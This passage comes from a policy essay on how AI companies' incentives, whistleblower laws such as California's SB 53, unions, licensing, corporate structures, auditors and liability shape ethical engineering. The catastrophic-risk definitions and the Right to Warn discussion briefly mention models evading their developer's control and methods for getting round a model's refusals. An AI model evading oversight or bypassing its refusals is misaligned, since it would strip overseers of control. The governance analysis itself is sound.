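All of these mechanisms need money or time, and advocates often justify them by arguing that ethics is good for business. A product manager told Madaio and colleagues that the company had to help its customers earn the trust of their own customers. Advocates can use this argument to win a budget from executives who would ignore a moral appeal. The claim is often true, since lawsuits and scandals are expensive.

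But a business case justifies preventing harm only when prevention is worth more to the company than it costs. Suppose delaying the hiring tool for three weeks to fix it would cost $300,000. The company estimates a 2% chance of losing a discrimination case, which would cost $5 million, so its expected loss is $100,000. Better rankings would bring in another $50,000 from satisfied customers. The fix is worth $150,000 to the company, half of what it costs, even if rejected mothers would lose $1 million in wages. If the chance of losing a case rose to 10%, the fix would be worth $550,000 and the company would make it, although the harm to the mothers would be the same.

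*Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022) found that business imperatives led teams testing for fairness to prioritise customers over marginalised groups. Requiring a business case also means that objectors must prove that a harm will cost the company money, which the intern at the company that depended on user engagement could not do.

A sensible compromise is to use the business case to get a review process, but not to decide what it covers. Executives might agree to hire reviewers because one lawsuit would cost more than the reviewers' salaries. The review rules can then require reviewers to consider harms to people who will never sue. This makes each decision less dependent on profit, although executives can still cut the process when money is short.

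### What changes conduct and what only might

Much of the strongest evidence comes from outside AI companies, and most of the evidence from inside them consists of what people say.

| Mechanism | Best evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Protected time | An experiment with theology students | Changed conduct, but not at work |
| Rewards and targets | Experiments on goals and pay | Changed conduct, sometimes for the worse |
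| Checklists | Hospital studies | Mixed in surgery, untested for AI fairness |
| Formal policies and committed leaders | Surveys of practitioners | Associated with better practice |
| Stop authority | A recollection of accessibility checks | May have changed releases at one company |
| Compulsory ethics method | Five student teams | More discussion, but no comparison group |
| Company values | Interviews at five businesses | Employees say that values guide them |
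| Routine channels | Nurses' experience with surgical checklists | Promising in hospitals, only proposed here |
| Shared decision-making | Interviews, mostly with founders | No evidence on products |
| Ethics codes | An experiment with imagined scenarios | No significant effect |

A company could learn much more by introducing a mechanism in stages. It might give reviewers the authority to stop releases in a randomly chosen half of its product groups in January, and in the rest in July. Until July, it could compare how many known flaws each half fixed before release. This would be easier than planting flaws in products, since every group would eventually get the same treatment and nobody would need to deceive the engineers. The company would have to count repaired products rather than completed forms. It would also need someone outside the groups to look for flaws in both halves, because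 otherwise the groups that searched hardest would appear to have the most problems.

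## Whistleblower protection, collective action and outside rules

Executives can undo any mechanism they set up. They can cut the testing period, move a reviewer to another team or lay the reviewer off. Most American employees work "at will", meaning an employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, so a promise not to punish anyone for raising a concern depends on the executives' willingness to keep it. Engineers who may have to object to something executives want need protection that the executives can't withdraw.

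### Dangers that break no law

California's general whistleblower law bars employers in every industry from retaliating against an employee who reports a suspected legal violation to a government agency or to someone in the company with the authority to correct it. LawAI, a legal think tank, points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that the law leaves out contractors and anyone who reports a danger that breaks no law. New York protects people who report substantial dangers to public health or safety, but most states don't.

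The engineer with the hiring tool is more likely to have whistleblower protection than many people at frontier labs. Software that scores mothers lower may violate discrimination law, so California's ordinary whistleblower law could protect her if she reported it. A researcher who fears that a new model will escape its developer's control, by contrast, may have no legal violation to report.

One way round this gap is to argue that a danger will lead to lawbreaking. Devin Kim, an early employee of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued it in June 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his claim that his supervisor fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to speak to the company's leaders about AI safety. Kim argues in the lawsuit that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts".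 xAI did not immediately comment, and may have had another reason for dismissing him.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, weeks after OpenAI gave up its restrictive exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about this gap. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that special governance structures would not change this. They asked the companies to commit to four things:

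- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested shares
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. The four OpenAI employees' anonymity suggests that they thought they might be punished, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI would have punished them.

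The last demand raises the most serious objection to whistleblowing in this industry, which is that a leak could help a competitor or a criminal. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, who signed the letter, separates trade secrets, which another organisation could use to copy a system, from other confidential information such as internal discussions. An email in which an executive refuses to pay for more monitoring might embarrass a company without helping anyone to build a model.

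Some safety information is dangerous to disclose even if it has no commercial value, such as a method for getting round a model's refusal to help with biological weapons. Hilton and colleagues accepted that once an adequate confidential process exists, staff should use it before going public. This seems a reasonable compromise, provided the company can't decide by itself whether its process is adequate. But their letter asked only for voluntary promises, which executives could later break or reinterpret.

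### California's SB 53

California turned some of the letter's proposals into law. The governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that September, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The special protection applies to "covered" employees, whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a covered colleague with the power to investigate.

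A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

If a company punishes a covered employee, the employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This burden matters because an employer can nearly always find another reason for a dismissal. A court can also block the punishment during the case and make a losing company pay the employee's legal fees.

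Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must update each whistleblower monthly and share reports with directors and officers quarterly, except those a report accuses. Through such a channel, a board would have had some chance of hearing about warnings like those two OpenAI employees emailed to executives before the Hugging Face attack.

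It is harder to say whether SB 53 would have protected those two employees. Their jobs would have had to make them "covered employees", and they would have needed good reason to believe that weak monitoring could lead to a catastrophe on the scale the law describes. LawAI thinks "covered employee" could mean anyone who works on information security, or only a small team that studies catastrophic risks. An engineer can't find out which reading is right without risking a job. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualified.

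Protection also depends on who receives the disclosure. SB 53 would not protect a disclosure to an outside safety organisation, like the one OpenAI's three dismissed researchers allegedly made, even if it would protect the same disclosure to the attorney general. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the law for leaving it unclear which authorities staff may approach.

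A protected report also does not guarantee that anyone will act. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. The labour commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the minimum revenue for a "large" developer under SB 53. A lawsuit by the employee would be a much bigger threat.

The computing threshold also limits the law's reach. According to LawAI, OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to meet it in late January 2026. One model above the threshold is enough for the law to cover a company's staff, but a future developer could build a very capable model without crossing it.

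### The American bill and the European rules

In May 2025 a bipartisan group of senators introduced a federal bill that would go further, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which went to committee. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider it the strongest proposal so far because it covers "substantial and specific" dangers even when they fall short of catastrophe. In June 2026 two of the bill's sponsors offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In early August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed only one AI law as enacted, and it concerned intimate images published without consent.

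The European Union's whistleblower directive has applied to violations of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives who might face retaliation. People can report directly to the authorities, and can go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

European law still protects reports of violations rather than of dangers in general. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk can itself be illegal, and many reports of danger can therefore be protected. The Act does less for engineers who report problems with the hiring tool, because most of its duties for high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants, do not apply yet. An engineer in San Francisco could probably report to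 European officials, but would struggle to use European law to challenge being fired.

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | Who can receive it | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | Violations of law | Agencies and managers | Damages, and a fine of up to $10,000 |
| SB 53 | Staff who handle critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Court orders, with a heavy burden of proof on the company |
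| Proposed US act | Employees, former employees and contractors | Substantial dangers and violations of federal law | Regulators, Congress, managers | Job back, double back pay and damages |
| EU directive | Anyone with a work link to the company | Violations of EU law, including the AI Act | Authorities, the company and sometimes the public | Employer must prove another reason for the punishment |

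### What protection is worth

Small details of wording can defeat a whistleblower law. In 2002, Congress protected people who reported fraud at listed companies. According to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), two of the senators behind that law later complained that the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. The AI whistleblower bill could have a similar problem, because it protects someone who reports a danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond", and a company could point to almost any response as its defence.

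The bill also does not address the incentives that matter most to some engineers. Gitau and colleagues note that it would not stop an employer from threatening a worker's visa, and that courts have not settled whether unvested shares count as lost pay. Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year, has $2.25 million in unvested shares and wins her case two years after being fired. Double back pay would give her $1.2 million. If the court did not count the shares as lost pay, she would still be $1.65 million worse off than if she had kept quiet, before any other damages.

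There is little hard evidence of how people use these laws. Kim's case can't test the new protections, because xAI dismissed him before they took effect. California's attorney general must start publishing anonymised annual figures on SB 53 reports in January 2027, but these will be ambiguous. A low number could mean that companies are safe, that their internal channels work or that staff are afraid to report.

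Corporate fraud has a longer record of whistleblowing than AI development does. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees who could be identified as having exposed a fraud, 82% were fired, quit under pressure or saw their duties change significantly. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries.

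The industries differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that some people need more than a promise that they will be no worse off to come forward. A reward for reporting AI risks would be harder to design, because there may be no stolen money to share, and it might attract weak claims.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" and raised concerns about children. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said it fired the executive for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which the executive denies. They argue that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that this discourages everyone who still works there. OpenAI may be telling the truth, but a law that makes employers prove their reasons for a dismissal would give a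 court a way to find out.

### Petitions, unions and professional bodies

An engineer who objects with colleagues is harder to punish. If a company is willing to dismiss five people over a letter, each signatory has a 50% chance of losing their job if ten people sign, but a 0.5% chance if 1,000 do. Organisers can make the early signatures safer by keeping all the names secret until, say, 500 people have signed.

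Google's staff succeeded in their protest against Project Maven in 2018, but later protests there have been less successful. In April 2024 the company dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract it shares with Amazon to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google kept the contract and said the dismissed employees had disrupted its offices, though some of them denied taking part.

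Microsoft also dismissed several employees in 2025 after protests over the Israeli military's use of its technology. That September it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The company credited the newspaper's reporting rather than the protesters. The protesters may have helped, since they had been demanding an investigation for months, but the published evidence seems to have been decisive.

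Frontier-lab employees got a better reception for their July 2026 letter, but they were asking for ways to slow AI development, which some of their executives also said they wanted. Petitioning executives to give up a contract is a much harder test of employees' influence.

A union could provide more lasting protection. American labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, even without a union, but it may not cover a protest about how customers use a product. A union contract can protect employees in such cases by requiring "just cause" for a dismissal. The engineer with the hiring tool could then object to a harm that broke no law, and the company would need a good reason to fire her.

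Few AI engineers have such a contract. The Alphabet Workers Union, founded in 2021, represents a small minority of Google's workforce, so the company generally has no duty to bargain with it. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were trying to unionise, partly over military work. Unions also include members whose jobs depend on the product, and a majority of the hiring team might vote to launch it.

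Professional bodies can support an engineer who has already lost a job. In 1972 the San Francisco area's rail system, BART, dismissed three engineers who had warned that its automatic train controls were unsafe. A train overran a station later that year. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers filed a court brief supporting the engineers, and the engineers settled their case. But AI engineers don't need to belong to a professional body, so expulsion is a weak threat to those who build harmful products.

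### Whether to license AI engineers

A licence would make that threat stronger. The state could require a licensed engineer to approve certain AI systems before release, and take away the licence of anyone who approved one carelessly. The engineer with the hiring tool could then tell her product manager that signing might end her career. Without a licence requirement, the company can ask a colleague to sign instead, but with one, the colleague would also need a licence and would face the same risk.

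Licensing could also give engineers a shared standard independent of their employers. It would suit areas with settled tests, such as accessibility or the security of personal data.

Much AI work, though, has no agreed standard for what a competent engineer should do. An examiner can't test whether someone knows the acceptable gap between men's and women's scores if neither law nor research has settled it. Exams would also go out of date quickly, and expensive ones might keep out capable people who learned the work without a degree. American states offered a licensing exam for software engineers from 2013, but most employers had no reason to ask for the licence. Only 81 people took the exam in five sittings, and its organisers dropped it in 2019.

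Responsibility is also hard to assign, because dozens of people may shape a model while executives decide when to release it. A company could pay one licensed engineer to sign everything and take the blame. Licensing every AI engineer therefore seems premature. A narrower rule would be more promising. It would require a named, qualified person to approve systems that affect jobs, credit or medical care, and would give that person access to all the test results and protection from dismissal for refusing.

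### Who controls a company with a mission

Legal protection helps people resist a company's incentives but leaves those incentives in place. Some AI companies have tried to change the incentives through their legal structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such corporations must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.

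Public benefit corporation status lets directors put safety before profit but rarely forces them to. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool cannot sue to enforce that duty. Companies can also give up the status, as xAI had done by May 2024. No court is publicly known to have used it to make an AI company give up revenue for safety.

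Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors, eventually a majority of the board, but they can't stop a particular release themselves. They also depend on the company for much of their information. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

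The trust has not publicly overruled management on a commercial decision. That could mean its directors prevent bad decisions in private, or that they agree with management. A useful test would be a case in which the trust's directors voted to delay a release that most executives wanted, and the minutes were later published.

At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, although it owned only about a quarter of the shares after a reorganisation in October 2025. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so in practice the board largely supervises itself. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made it a condition of the reorganisation that directors consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security.

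OpenAI's non-profit has the clearest record of using its power. The chair of its safety committee described two formal requests for a delay, which is more than outsiders know of any similar body. But when the non-profit's board used its strongest power in 2023 and dismissed Altman, staff and investors reversed the decision within days. A board with the legal right to overrule a business can still fail to do so if the people it needs can leave together.

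State officials had more success in influencing OpenAI's structure. The company had planned to free its business from the non-profit's control, but dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the two attorneys general. The attorneys general could threaten to go to court, and OpenAI's staff could not sway them by resigning.

### Auditors inside the labs

Outsiders can judge a lab's safety only if they can see its work. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access like that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would check safety practices and report incidents.

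METR tried something similar when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It had extensive access to private data and was free to share its main conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible safety reason, but removing that information would also help a company that wanted to protect its lead, and readers can't check which reason mattered more.

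The arrangement did let METR disagree in public, although Anthropic still decided what to release. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models", so METR's review may not have prompted the statement.

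Auditors' incentives also affect what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported that a factory met the limit when it didn't. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories reduced their pollution.

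This is some of the best evidence that an outside rule can change what a business does, because the researchers measured the pollution itself. The result may not transfer fully to AI, where danger is harder to measure than smoke. The state also had pollution limits to enforce and could punish factories that broke them. But a regulator could easily copy the method by collecting a fee from every lab, choosing each lab's auditors and having a second team repeat some of the tests.

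An independent-audit requirement was removed from California's SB 53 before the bill passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but lets them decide how much to use them.

### Making harm expensive

Regulation and liability directly change a company's calculation. In the earlier example, the $300,000 fix to the hiring tool pays for itself once the chance of losing a $5 million discrimination case reaches 5%, because the fix then avoids an expected loss of $250,000 and brings in $50,000 from satisfied customers.

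Whistleblower protection and liability can strengthen each other. With a 2% chance of being found liable, the company would rather launch without the fix. If an engineer could safely tell the state about the test results, that chance might rise to 6%, and the fix would be worth $350,000. Her product manager would then have a business reason to listen to her, even if nobody filed a report.

Liability is less effective against catastrophes, because no company can pay for more damage than it is worth. Executives may also doubt that a court could trace a harm to their model. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft bill from October 2026 that would make it easier for people to sue AI developers. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed the following month for four advocacy groups, asks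 a California court for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over their development of AI. The case is too new to have changed anything, but an order to stop would not depend on whether a company could afford the damages.

Regulators have already overridden a company's commercial decision to offer an AI product. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and within days the company took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks. The service returned after OpenAI added privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data, and an age check.

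The usual objection to such rules is that they produce documents instead of safety, and SB 53 could have this effect. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but it writes that framework itself. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that promises to pause under strict conditions could therefore be penalised if it didn't pause, while one that promises to "consider" a pause probably wouldn't be. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to make promises vaguer, which could encourage the compliance theatre that engineers have described.

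Written safety policies are useful if someone checks whether labs follow them. Before California's SB 53, an employee who saw a lab ignore its published safety policy might have had no legal violation to report. The employee can now cite both the policy and the law that makes it binding. Regulators could reduce the incentive to write vague policies by setting some minimum tests themselves.

The size of the penalty matters as well. If delaying a model for a month would cost a lab $500 million, the lab won't delay it to avoid a $1 million fine. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which is $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

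### Acting alone or together

A lab that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Suppose a month's delay would cost each of two labs $100 million if both delayed, but a lab that delayed alone would lose $600 million because customers would switch to the other. If the executives of both labs think the delay would prevent $300 million worth of harm, they would accept a joint delay but refuse to delay alone. More ethical executives might put a higher value on preventing the harm, but a rule that binds both labs would secure the delay without replacing the current executives.

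Anthropic backed SB 53, according to the California State Assembly, while industry groups such as Chamber of Progress opposed it. A company that already publishes its safety policies might support such a law because it loses little when its competitors must do the same. That is also why smaller companies suspect large ones of supporting rules that only large companies can afford to follow, although SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with high revenue.

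A federal law would bind all the American labs, though not labs in China, but in September 2026 Congress showed little sign of passing one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Congress had three AI bills, including one to ban superintelligence, and had not set a date to vote on any of them. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, described senators from both parties pressing their leaders for a vote on one.

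Labs could also agree on limits among themselves, but competitors who jointly hold back a product may break antitrust law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes an attempt to remove that obstacle. An exemption would need to be narrow, since companies could use the same meetings to fix prices or shut out a newcomer.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a version that each lab could adopt individually. The labs would use common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A lab would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits.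 It doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, so a lab could respect the limit and still make its models much more capable. Competitors would also need to trust each other's figures, which is a strong reason to have auditors whom the labs neither choose nor pay.
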